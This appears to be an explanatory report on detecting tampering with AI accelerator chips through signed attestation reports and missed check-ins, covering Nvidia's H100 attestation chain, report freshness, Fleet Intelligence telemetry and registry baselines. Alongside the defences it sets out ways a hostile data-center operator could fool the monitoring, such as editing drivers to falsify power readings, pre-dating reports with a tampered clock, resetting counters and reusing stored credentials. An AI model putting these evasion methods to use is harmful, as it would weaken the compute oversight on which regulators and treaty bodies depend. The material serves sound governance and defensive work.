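# Detecting tampering with AI chips through remote reports and missed check-ins

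## What an overseer can learn from a chip without visiting it

Remote tamper detection is a way to check from a distance whether anyone has altered an AI chip. At set times, the chip sends a digitally signed statement about its condition, and a computer elsewhere compares it with what an unaltered chip would send. If the statement doesn't match or never arrives, there is reason to suspect tampering and investigate further.

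AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data center GPUs (graphics processing units), and the largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of them. Tampering can mean replacing a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, or working on the silicon itself. The likely aim is to remove a restriction or make the chip report something false. The overseer is whoever has a right to receive the chip's reports, whether a regulator, a chipmaker, a treaty body or a third party acting for one of them. The operator runs the data center and has physical control of the chips.

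### Who would want such reports

Export control agencies have the most immediate use for remote reports and check-ins. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers have kept evading the rules. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because only detected schemes leave a record. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller between its designer and its final user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces likely smuggling routes through university purchases and through transshipment in Southeast Asia. Feldgoise does not expect enforcement to stop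 all smuggling. He thinks the realistic goal is to find and disrupt the large rings.

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would each want to know that the others were keeping the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Seven call for on-site inspectors and four for verification mechanisms on the chips themselves, so remote reports would normally be used alongside visits. Remote reports matter more where visits are unwelcome. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that sensitive facilities might accept more automated verification in return for less physical access by foreign inspectors.

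Owners worried about theft also want to protect their chips from tampering. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, must be unencrypted in the chip while it computes, so the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for tamper protection around the computing cores as well as around the parts that hold keys. An honest operator may also want a cheap way to show a regulator that its chips are still where they should be.

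All of these parties would presumably prefer chips that nobody could alter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reserves "tamper-proof" for measures that defeat every relevant attacker, whatever their skill and budget. A tamper-evident measure leaves an attack possible but lets an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply. AI chips are hard to make tamper-proof. They draw hundreds of watts, so any protective enclosure has to let heat out without giving attackers a way in. An enclosure that wipes or destroys the chip when its sensors trip would also have to be extremely reliable, because even a small rate of false alarms would disrupt training on thousands of chips. The microscopes and ion beams that attackers use are also getting cheaper.

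Detection is less demanding because the attack only has to leave one trace that somebody notices, and a false alarm can lead to a phone call instead of a disabled chip. It is still not easy. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the growing complexity of chips hampers attackers but also makes it harder for defenders to find a hidden malicious circuit.

### The cryptography behind a report

Suppose an overseer receives a message, supposedly from a certain chip, that the chip is running approved firmware. Any laptop could have sent it. Including the chip's serial number does not help much, since anyone who has read the number can repeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests tying a chip's identity to a secret key. A few standard cryptographic tools let the overseer test the message's claims.

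A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An overseer who knows the hash of the approved firmware can therefore check the firmware a chip has loaded by comparing hashes, without seeing the firmware itself. A measurement is a hash of firmware or settings that the chip records as it starts or runs. Reference values are the measurements that an untampered chip should produce.

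Public-key cryptography shows who sent the measurement. It uses two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. No existing computer can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The holder uses the private key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, and the check fails if someone has altered even one character. A valid signature is evidence of where a message came from, but not that the message is true.

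Each chip signs its reports with its own private key, called an attestation key. The overseer can trust those reports only if the key never leaves the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner who could read the key could load it onto a chip in another location and have that chip answer instead.

Altered firmware could still report the hash of the original. To prevent this, a small part of the chip called the root of trust measures the first piece of firmware before it runs. The root of trust is usually fixed circuitry and permanently stored code, and the overseer trusts it without further proof. The rest of the chain of measurements builds on that first measurement.

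A genuine report from last month would still carry a valid signature today, so the overseer sends a nonce (a random number used only once) with each request, and the chip includes it in what it signs. The overseer can recognize an old report because its nonce doesn't match the one in the current request.

A service called the verifier checks the signed statement, known as an attested report. It confirms the signature and the nonce, compares the measurements with the reference values and returns a verdict. The whole procedure is called remote attestation.

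### Failed checks, odd contents and silence

An overseer who relies on these tools can receive three kinds of warning, and they call for different responses.

A report fails its check if the signature does not match the chip's public key, the nonce is stale, or the firmware's hash is not among the reference values. A failed check is the clearest warning sign, but it does not always mean tampering. The hash will also fail to match if an operator installs a legitimate update before the verifier has the new reference values.

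A report can also pass every cryptographic check and still conflict with other things the overseer knows. A count of operating hours might be lower than it was a week ago, or a chip registered in Frankfurt might answer a server in Tokyo within five milliseconds, when light would need about sixty for the round trip. The suspicion comes from comparing the report with earlier reports, with records or with physics, and its strength depends on how good those other sources are.

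An overseer can also learn from a missing report, but only if one was due, so monitoring schemes set times for reports. These scheduled reports are called check-ins, and one that does not arrive within the allowed window is a missed check-in. Absence detection means treating a missed check-in as a possible sign of physical attack, because an attacker who wants to open a chip and work on the silicon will generally have to take it out of service first. O'Gara and colleagues add that electronic safeguards may stop working when the chip has no power, so the chip is also most exposed while it is offline.

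A missed check-in is the most ambiguous of these warnings. It may only mean that a network went down or that a chip failed, which happens often enough in large clusters that operators regularly replace chips. Some attacks also cause no missed check-ins, since an attacker can measure a chip's power consumption while the chip keeps working.

None of this helps with a chip that the overseer has never registered, because it has no key on file and no check-in to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. An overseer would need to look for those chips using customs data, satellite images and informants.

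### When the operator is the adversary

Ordinary computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. Cloud providers already use remote attestation to assure customers that their data is safe on rented servers. With oversight of AI chips, however, the users themselves may want to defeat the mechanism, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, and they have physical access to the chip.

The operator controls the building, so it can open a server in private and take as long as it likes. It also controls the power supply, so it can switch off a chip along with any safeguard that needs electricity. Every report crosses the operator's network. Without the signing key, the operator cannot change a signed report undetected, but it can delay or drop one and blame a faulty cable. Commercial security features were not designed to handle an operator with this much control. In *Hardware-Level Governance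 of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that designers of confidential computing, the technology behind most chip attestation, generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Ansari also quotes a RAND report on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center GPU, which found that the chip's existing features do not protect its operation from physical attack.

How much detection helps depends on whether the operator minds getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attackers: those who will spend little and very much want to avoid discovery, those who will spend a great deal but still want to stay hidden, and those who do not care who finds out. Detection can deter the first two. Against an openly defiant operator, it only gives the overseer early notice, and any consequences have to be imposed by other means.

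### Ansari's case for tamper evidence

How much protection against tampering is enough depends on the attacker, and Ansari distinguishes three tiers. Ansari argues that policy writers are wrong to treat "tamper-proof" as a property that a chip either has or lacks.

Commercial actors who want to save on licensing costs or avoid reporting mostly use logical rather than physical attacks. They load modified firmware where the startup checks are weak, rearrange their workloads so that a classifier does not recognize them, or exploit a flaw in the code that checks a usage license. Signed firmware and a hardware root of trust can in principle counter these attacks, and high-end accelerators already have both in some form.

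Well-resourced non-state groups, working from countries that leave them alone, can attack the hardware, but only selectively. They can record a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions while it performs a cryptographic operation and work out the secret key from the pattern. They can also disturb the supply voltage at the right instant to make a check return the wrong answer. The equipment is commercially available. Ansari doubts that some of the proposed defenses leave enough room for countermeasures. One published design spreads thousands of small security circuits across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, and experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that this leaves little room.

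Nation-states have semiconductor laboratories where staff can strip a chip's packaging, probe its internal wires and rewire its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious threat from a state is a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, because it affects an entire production run.

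Ansari therefore derives a standard less demanding than tamper-proofing. For commercial and non-state attackers, getting around the mechanism should cost more than complying. For states, an attack should leave evidence that someone can later find by inspecting chips, cutting samples open or spotting inconsistencies in a registry. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect any diversion of nuclear material by a government, though they cannot physically stop it.

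The standard is sensible, but it depends heavily on the claim that physical attacks do not scale, and some attackers may need to compromise only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme meant to prevent large training runs by letting chips connect only within small groups. A handful of compromised chips could pass training updates between groups of otherwise untouched ones. Remote monitoring can also miss backdoors added at the factory. If every chip in a production run has the same hidden flaw from its first day, its reports never change and there is no anomaly to notice. Two of Ansari's three ways of finding a state's tampering require someone to handle the chips. Remote reports can provide the third, the inconsistent record, and can help inspectors decide which chips to open.

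Today, remote reporting is mainly a fleet management tool that operators adopt by choice, but this is beginning to change. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported on November 30 that Nvidia will require specialist GPU cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring service. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and the Chip Security Act, which would legally require location verification for advanced chips, was still before Congress. Attestation that could withstand a state that has the chips is still a proposal, and Ansari rates it as needing more research and development.

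## How a chip produces a signed report and how it is checked

Nvidia's H100 GPU can already sign reports about its own firmware, and Nvidia runs a service that checks them. Nvidia designed this system for cloud customers, but an overseer would probably build on it.

Nvidia has published only part of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the rest by comparing Nvidia's patents with messages intercepted between an H100 and its driver (the software through which a server controls its GPU). Some details remain uncertain, including which of the GPU's internal processors produces the report.

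### From power-on to signature

An H100 uses a procedure called secure boot to block firmware that Nvidia has not signed. The first code to run sits in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. It checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of a small security processor and starts that firmware only if the signature is valid. The security processor then checks the next piece of firmware, which the driver supplies from the server's memory, and that piece checks the main control firmware before launching it.

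Secure boot doesn't give a distant overseer any record of what started. An old firmware version with a known security hole may also pass, since it has a genuine Nvidia signature. The GPU therefore also hashes its firmware and settings, a practice known as measured boot. Each layer of software has to measure the next one before starting it, and no layer may be able to change the record about itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain this in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

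Many servers protect these records with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the main board. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only "extend" a register, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Malicious code that starts late can add a measurement but cannot remove earlier ones. An H100 report lists its measurements in 64 separate records.

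The GPU also needs a key for signing. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses, tiny switches that can be set only once. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives the attestation key from this key and measurements of its firmware, so the attestation key changes if the firmware does. The GPU then uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization.

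The verifier then sends its nonce to the GPU, which puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with the attestation key. The report stores the measurements in 64 records, each containing a hash, its size and a code for the type of measurement. Another block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions. Nvidia documents a similar request for the switches in its newer GB200 racks, sent through a separate management controller.

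### From signature to verdict

The verifier first establishes whose key signed the report. It gathers a chain of five certificates: one for the attestation key, one for the device's identity, and Nvidia's provisioning, model and root certificates. Each of the first four is signed with the key of the next certificate in the chain. The root certificate is signed with its own key, so its signature alone cannot prove that it is genuine. The verifier therefore discards the root certificate that the driver supplied and uses a copy it already has. Otherwise, a compromised driver could present a complete false chain.

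The verifier then queries an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, as it might after learning that a key had leaked. If the certificate chain is valid, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature and nonce.

The verifier then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching reference values from Nvidia. The IETF wiki shows sample entries, each for a specific driver or firmware release. The reference files have their own signatures and certificate chains. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, Nvidia can revoke the certificate behind a reference file so that verifiers stop trusting its values. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the allowed values and fails the GPU if any measurement doesn't match.

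Customers can run these checks themselves or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. Nvidia collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses the service, so it already has a rough record of where reports come from. Other companies' verifiers may also depend on Nvidia's service. Intel sells an attestation service that forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia and cannot return a result when Nvidia's service is down.

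The signed result is easier to read than the raw report. These are the main fields in version 3.0, as listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `hwmodel`, `ueid` | GPU model and unique device identifier |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version`, `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | Driver and firmware versions |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot is on |
| `dbgstat` | Whether debugging functions are on |
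| `eat_nonce`, `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | The nonce, and whether the one in the report matches it |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | Expiry date, revocation status and any reason for revocation |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | Whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the reference values |
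| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Overall success or failure |

No field covers the chip's location, operating hours or the physical condition of its package. The result also includes little information about why a comparison failed. Version 1.0 of Nvidia's remote service listed the records that did not match, but the field list for version 3.0 includes only success or failure.

An overseer would want that detail because genuine chips sometimes fail attestation. Nvidia warned customers about one such case, which affected some GPUs of the H100's generation. Its diagnostic tools had repaired faulty memory by programming fuses to permanently switch off the bad channels, and this changed the GPUs' measurements. Older drivers did not recognize the new values as legitimate, so the GPUs failed attestation until their owners updated the driver.

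*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warns that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly judged untrustworthy. The group also notes that attestation does not improve security if the verifier only logs the results and nobody reads them.

### Who vouches for what

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work of attestation into roles. The division makes it easier to see whom an overseer has to trust.

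| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | Who would fill it in chip oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The chip |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably, for example by certifying its key | The chipmaker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The chipmaker, perhaps with an outside auditor |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence against the reference values and a policy | Nvidia's service today; a regulator, treaty body or third party could run another |
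| Relying party | Uses the verdict to make a decision | The overseer |

One organization can fill several roles. If Nvidia is the endorser, reference value provider and verifier, the overseer learns that a chip is running firmware Nvidia approves of and has to trust Nvidia about the rest. Running a separate verifier would help only partly, since the reference values would still come from Nvidia. A matching hash also does not show that the firmware is safe. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only if it is tied to something like an audit, and that it means little if a government has forced a provider to install a compromised version. It suggests using a shared audit that all customers can rely on, or publishing the software together with a log that nobody can secretly rewrite.

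The operator has no role in the table, though all the messages cross its network. Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for these messages. In the "passport" model, the chip sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed verdict and presents that to the relying party. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. An operator worried about confidentiality would presumably prefer the passport model, because the overseer doesn't need to see the evidence. An overseer who wants to look for odd patterns across many reports would have more data under the background-check model.

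### Proving that a report is fresh

The nonce stops an operator from answering with a report saved before a firmware change. *Remote Attestation*, a research review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), describes nonces as the usual defense against this attack. The chip doesn't need a clock, but the verifier has to send a message first and store each nonce until the answer arrives or the time limit passes.

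With timestamps, a chip can sign the current time and send its report without waiting for a request. This requires a clock that the overseer can trust. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many secure computing environments the only clock is outside the protected area. In chip oversight, the operator might control that clock and could set it forward, collect reports dated over the next several months, alter the chip, and then send in each report when its date came.

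Each report includes a counter value that increases with every report, and the verifier rejects any report whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. This stops an operator from reusing a report, but it proves only the order of the reports, not when the chip signed them. An operator could hold an unused report and deliver it weeks later, as long as the verifier had not accepted a report with a higher number in the meantime. To handle restarts, the design in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) resets the counter at every reboot and requires the machine to complete a full new attestation before it is trusted again.

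For large fleets, Birkholz and colleagues also describe a scheme in which a central server regularly broadcasts a new value, called an epoch ID, and every device includes the latest one in its reports. The verifier then doesn't have to track a separate nonce for each chip, but an old report stays usable until the next broadcast.

Against an operator who may be cheating, nonces are the safest choice, because they depend on neither an outside clock nor the honest delivery of earlier reports. But even a nonce dates only the signature. The chip may have taken the measurements much earlier. Birkholz and colleagues give a test that counts both delays:

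(time of verdict − time nonce sent) + (time signed − time measured) < limit

If the verifier reaches its verdict three seconds after sending the nonce, but the chip took its measurements at startup 90 days ago, the report fails any age limit shorter than 90 days. The chip has to report how long ago it took the measurements, so the test is useful only if the verifier trusts the chip to track elapsed time.

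### Checking again after startup

Data center chips can run for weeks or months between restarts. In that time, an attacker who finds a flaw in the running firmware may be able to insert code into memory without changing the stored file that the chip hashed at startup. The chip could then respond to a new request, with a new nonce, by signing the old hash again.

Current practice mostly verifies a machine at boot and assumes that nothing changes afterward, which Spina and colleagues consider its main gap. The research organization MITRE published their framework, written with two security companies, as a public review draft in May 2026. The framework divides the evidence into three layers.

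The platform layer covers the hardware's identity and its firmware. The verifier checks the server's main processor and each GPU separately, using nonces derived from the same inputs so that an operator cannot substitute a report from another machine. If one GPU in an eight-GPU server fails its check, the whole server fails.

The image layer covers the software loaded onto the machine, such as the operating system, the applications and the AI model. The system compares hashes and signatures with an approved list. Hashing model weights at every start would be too slow because they can exceed 100 gigabytes, so the system checks them for changes as it decrypts them. The vendor's reference values for the operating system take precedence over the customer's. This would matter in oversight, where the operator has administrator rights and might otherwise approve its own modified operating system.

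The runtime layer repeats its checks while the machine works, by default every 60 seconds. It checks for changes to important tables in the core of the operating system and for unexpected programs or network connections. It can return a pass, a failure or an alert. Alerts give operators time to learn what normal behavior looks like before they enforce anything.

If any layer fails its check, the whole machine fails, and the draft recommends withdrawing the keys the machine needs to decrypt its data. A machine that stops reporting also fails. An authorized party can request an immediate check at any time, for instance after a tip or during an investigation, and receives the same evidence as in a scheduled check. Unannounced checks are useful to an overseer because the operator cannot plan around them.

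The framework would help less with accelerators than with the servers around them, because its runtime checks mostly cover the operating system and applications on the main processor. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about behavior inside a GPU, such as memory access patterns, depends on what the vendor makes available and has no standard yet. They also concede that an attacker who stays within the expected pattern of behavior will not trigger an alarm. More frequent software checks still would not reveal changes to the hardware.

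### What a valid report leaves open

The cryptography in Nvidia's attestation shows that a key Nvidia certified has signed certain measurements, and that those measurements match values Nvidia published. It does not show that the silicon, the package around it or the board beneath it is unaltered. This is narrower than Nvidia's description of attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended."

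The measurements are hashes of data, such as firmware and settings. An attacker can cut a wire inside the chip or attach a probe to the board without changing that data. If the attacker rewires the circuit that enforces a restriction but leaves the firmware unchanged, the chip can still produce the same 64 records as before, with a valid signature.

Attestation can catch some physical changes. The repaired GPUs failed because their measurements reflected fuse settings, so attestation could also catch a tamperer who changed the same fuses. But this works only if the designers chose to measure the changed feature and the verifier knows its correct value. Nvidia's *TPM Reference Measurements* includes only values that stay the same from one unit to the next, so a verifier that relies on this list has no reference values for features unique to a particular machine.

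Ansari notes that designers of confidential computing set physical attacks aside, and attestation researchers do the same. Banks and colleagues found that attestation protocols usually assume there is no physical attacker, because a protocol cannot defend against one. Gu and colleagues exclude attackers who open the chip's package, on the grounds that opening it is difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. Spina and colleagues leave physical attacks to the cloud provider's own security measures, but in chip oversight the provider may be the attacker. If it extracted the attestation key, it could sign any measurements it liked.

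## Choosing what chips report and recording a baseline

A signed report can only reveal a change to something the chip measures, so an overseer has to choose early on what each chip must report. For each value, the overseer has to consider how useful it is for detecting tampering, whether the operator could change it before it reaches the overseer, and how much it reveals about the operator's work.

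### Signed by the chip or read by the server

Most readings are not protected by a signature, as attested reports are. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes a monitoring system in which the GPU's readings pass through the driver, a management library, and a data collection program to an agent, a background program that sends them to Nvidia. All of this software runs on the operator's server, so an operator with administrator rights could edit the driver to subtract 200 watts from every power reading, and the agent would pass on the lower figure.

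Attesting the GPU might not expose the edited driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a developer reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver module. One user's post is weak evidence, but the result would make sense if the "driver" measurements cover only the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.

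The table lists fields an overseer might want. The second column describes Nvidia GPUs that support attestation.

| Field | Does the chip sign it today? | Value for detecting tampering | What it reveals about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes for the device identifier; software reads the serial number | Essential, since every other field depends on it | Size of the fleet |
| Firmware measurements and versions | Yes | High | How promptly it installs updates |
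| Debug state | Yes | High | Occasional troubleshooting |
| Boot count and uptime | No; software reads the last boot time | High | Maintenance schedule |
| Tamper-sensor state | No such field | High, if the chip has sensors | Almost nothing |
| Error counts | No | Moderate | Condition of its hardware |
| Power and temperature | No | Moderate | When it is busy, and roughly with what |
| Usage counters | No | Low, unless the rules limit computing itself | Type and scale of its AI work |

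The source of a GPU's reported identity matters even when nobody is cheating. Nvidia fixed a bug in its monitoring service that gave duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, according to the release notes for *Fleet Intelligence*. Identifying a GPU by a key inside the chip avoids this problem. The signed result can also include a list of the GPU's links to the switches that connect it with other GPUs, according to Nvidia's field list. That list should change if someone moves the GPU to another server.

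If a chip reports only whether debugging is on at that moment, someone could switch it on, change a setting and switch it off again before the next report. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the company's ConnectX-8 network adapter reports both whether a debug token (a permission to use debugging functions) is in use and whether anyone has applied one since the last reset. The bits that record these events are all clear in the reference value, so either event would cause a mismatch.

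An attacker could still reset the device afterward, so the overseer would also want a boot count. A counter inside the chip that only goes up would be better evidence than the last boot time, which comes from a server clock that the operator can set. A server's TPM already includes a count of resets in the statements it signs, but a GPU would need its own counter.

Tamper sensors would be valuable for a similar reason. A sensor without a battery records nothing while the chip is unplugged, so the report should include whether the sensor has had power continuously since the last check-in.

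Even if more fields were signed, some would be less reliable than others. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data center hardware designs, describes the optional fields in its attestation format as "typically non-verifiable." A verifier can compare a firmware hash with a published value, but has no such reference value for a temperature reading. Unsigned readings still have some use, since an operator who falsifies them has to keep dozens of values consistent with each other.

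### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, built to help customers keep their GPUs running, is the closest thing to this kind of reporting in use today. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as opt-in software that customers would install themselves. It became generally available in 2026 and is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data center GPUs. Customers have to apply, and Nvidia reviews the applications, according to its *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*. Under the planned requirement, specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software.

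The agent records details of each machine, including GPU serial numbers and board IDs, firmware and driver versions, the last boot time and the public IP address. It also takes regular readings of power, temperature, clock speeds, memory errors, driver and hardware faults, and activity in different parts of the GPU. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* gives a reason for collecting each item, mostly to do with maintenance, performance or inventory.

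By default, the agent sends unsigned telemetry every minute and an inventory every hour, but it attests the GPUs only every 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. The operator can shorten the attestation interval to five minutes, but can also turn attestation off, stretch the telemetry interval to a full day or exclude whole groups of readings. A single command unenrolls the machine, according to Nvidia's *Usage*. These options are reasonable in a tool for customers, but an overseer would have to fix the settings and ask about any change.

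Fleet Intelligence supports GPU generations from Ampere, which includes the A100, to Vera Rubin, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs can send it signed reports, a process called attestation. The service collects only unsigned readings from the H100, a Hopper chip, even though the H100 can sign reports when customers use Nvidia's confidential computing tools. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, attestation in Fleet Intelligence applies only to machines that are not in confidential computing mode.

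The agent is read-only, so an overseer could not use it to change a GPU's settings, slow the chip down or disable it. Nvidia says the agent collects only telemetry and machine state, which would exclude customers' models and data. The agent's source code is public, so operators can check this, but they can also modify the code. The agent stores its login credential on the operator's machine, so a dishonest operator could presumably use the credential to send invented readings from another program.

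The operator's staff see the data through a dashboard in Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days. Nvidia also gathers anonymous information about faults across all its customers to help predict failures. When a cloud company rents out GPUs, both the company and its tenant can view groups of related faults, and the company can set its own alerts for the tenant's machines.

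An operator could also give a regulator access. Other programs can retrieve the service's data through an interface, and the agent can send readings to any server that accepts a common open format, according to Nvidia (2026). A regulator could therefore run its own collection server. Customers can also request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature shows that the report came from Nvidia's service, but Nvidia cannot vouch for unsigned readings sent by the operator's server.

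### Turning existing counters into a meter

An overseer enforcing a limit on computing would want each chip to measure how much computing it does. The H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Ansari describes a proposal to adapt these counters and add logic that sets a maximum according to a license. Even without a license, an overseer could subtract last month's count from this month's to find how much computing the chip had done.

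The subtraction works only if nobody can reset the count. Fleet Intelligence's lifetime totals of memory errors only increase, but its energy total resets to zero whenever someone reloads the driver. An operator could run a GPU hard for a month, reload the driver and then show a low energy figure.

Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of three metering designs against a hostile operator, because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging. An attacker who controlled the firmware could pause a counter, reset it or report a different number. Signing the count and attesting the firmware would not stop an attacker who exploited a flaw in genuine firmware while it was running.

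A better meter would keep its count in circuitry that the firmware can read but not change. One design goes further and puts a separate processor inside a protective enclosure to monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. According to Ansari, nobody has yet published how much this would slow the chip down. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take four more years to reach enough data centers. In the meantime, Ansari would use the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate. That seems reasonable, but the counters would be a poor basis for a treaty between rivals.

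### What the readings reveal about the operator's work

Usage counters are also the most intrusive item on the list. GPUs have separate circuits for different number formats, and Fleet Intelligence measures activity in each. Heavy use of the integer circuits suggests the operator is running a compressed model for users. Half-precision activity points to training or running AI models, while double precision is more typical of scientific simulation. Traffic between GPUs roughly indicates how many are working on the same job.

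Leaving out these counters would not completely hide a chip's workload. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using power consumption, network traffic, processor utilization and memory bandwidth. Those results come from cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who disguise their workloads. An overseer who collected such readings every minute might therefore learn a lot about honest operators but much less about dishonest ones.

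The fields most useful for detecting tampering are mostly those that reveal least about the fleet. A chip could sign its identity, firmware measurements, debug state, boot counts and tamper-sensor state, which give away little beyond the fleet's size and maintenance habits. Lifetime error counts are also fairly harmless to share. Power and temperature are harder to decide on because hourly averages would hide the pattern of individual jobs but could also hide a brief interruption.

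Detailed activity readings are hard to justify for tamper detection. If an overseer's rules limit how much computing is done, one cumulative total per chip might be enough. Nvidia's sample configuration for the agent excludes the profiling readings, which suggests that an operator can manage a fleet without them.

An operator could also keep detailed readings on site and send the overseer only a hash of each day's log. If something looked suspicious later, the overseer could request the log and check it against the hash. A match would show that nobody had edited the log since that day, though the log could still have been false when the operator wrote it.

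### Enrolling a chip and updating its record

Many of these fields are useful only when compared with earlier values, which an overseer records when it enrolls the chip. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the operator enrolls a server in Fleet Intelligence by creating a token, running a command on the server and supplying the site's name, and the server appears in the dashboard within about five minutes. If the operator had already tampered with the chip, the altered readings would become the baseline.

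Someone the overseer trusts should enroll each chip before the operator receives it, probably at the factory or where the servers are assembled. The overseer would check a signed report from the chip, then store the chip's public key in a registry with its serial number, board, firmware measurements and intended site. The site is unverified until a location check supports it.

Published reference values cannot replace this baseline because they omit values specific to one device. For instance, the ConnectX-8 adapter reports a hash of its individual hardware configuration. A change in that hash could be an important warning, but a verifier would notice the change only if someone had recorded the original value while a trusted party still held the device.

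A chip's normal power draw, temperature and error rate are harder to record at a factory because they depend on cooling and workload. One solution is to run the same short test program at the factory and again after installation. The operator controls the server by then, so the second set of readings should count for less unless an inspector is present.

The registry also has to reflect legitimate changes to chips. For example, after the memory repair that made some Hopper GPUs fail attestation, their old measurements would never match again. Nvidia advises affected customers to show its notice to their security teams as confirmation that a known hardware change caused the failure. An overseer should ask for more, because the notice doesn't prove that a particular GPU had the repair, and an operator who had tampered with a chip could point to the same notice. A repair center could instead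 sign a record of the GPU's identity, the date, and its measurements before and after the repair. The overseer would then have to trust the repair center or send someone to enroll the chip again.

Firmware updates are easier to handle if the chipmaker publishes the new reference values before releasing the update. The registry should record when each chip switched versions. It should also record the firmware's security version number, which the ConnectX-8 includes in its reports, so that a return to an older, less secure version is easy to spot.

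When an operator sells a chip, the registry must record the new owner and site, ideally confirmed by both buyer and seller, and keep the chip's key and history unchanged. Fleet Intelligence's default of 365 days would be too short to preserve that history, since a chip may change hands after several years. The service can also be set to remove machines automatically after they have been offline for a chosen period, although it keeps a list of the removals. An overseer would need full records for the life of every chip, including chips that have stopped reporting.

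## Anomalies a tampered chip would show

An overseer that has a baseline for each chip can compare every new report with it. Firmware changes tend to produce clear, signed evidence, while hardware changes often produce none. The table shows how each kind of tampering would probably affect the reports of a current Nvidia data center GPU.

| Tampering | Expected anomaly | Does the chip sign it? |
|---|---|---|
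| Replaced firmware | A measurement that matches no reference value | Yes |
| Rolled-back firmware | A known but outdated measurement, and a lower version number than before | Yes |
| Debug access switched on | A change in the debug state | Yes, while access stays on |
| Hardware added to the board | A restart, then perhaps a small shift in power or temperature | No |
| Opened package | Time offline, then perhaps a change in how the chip heats up | No |
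| Disabled tamper sensor | Readings that stop, freeze or become too regular | No such field exists |
| Suppressed usage counts | Low counts alongside high power, heat or metered electricity | No |
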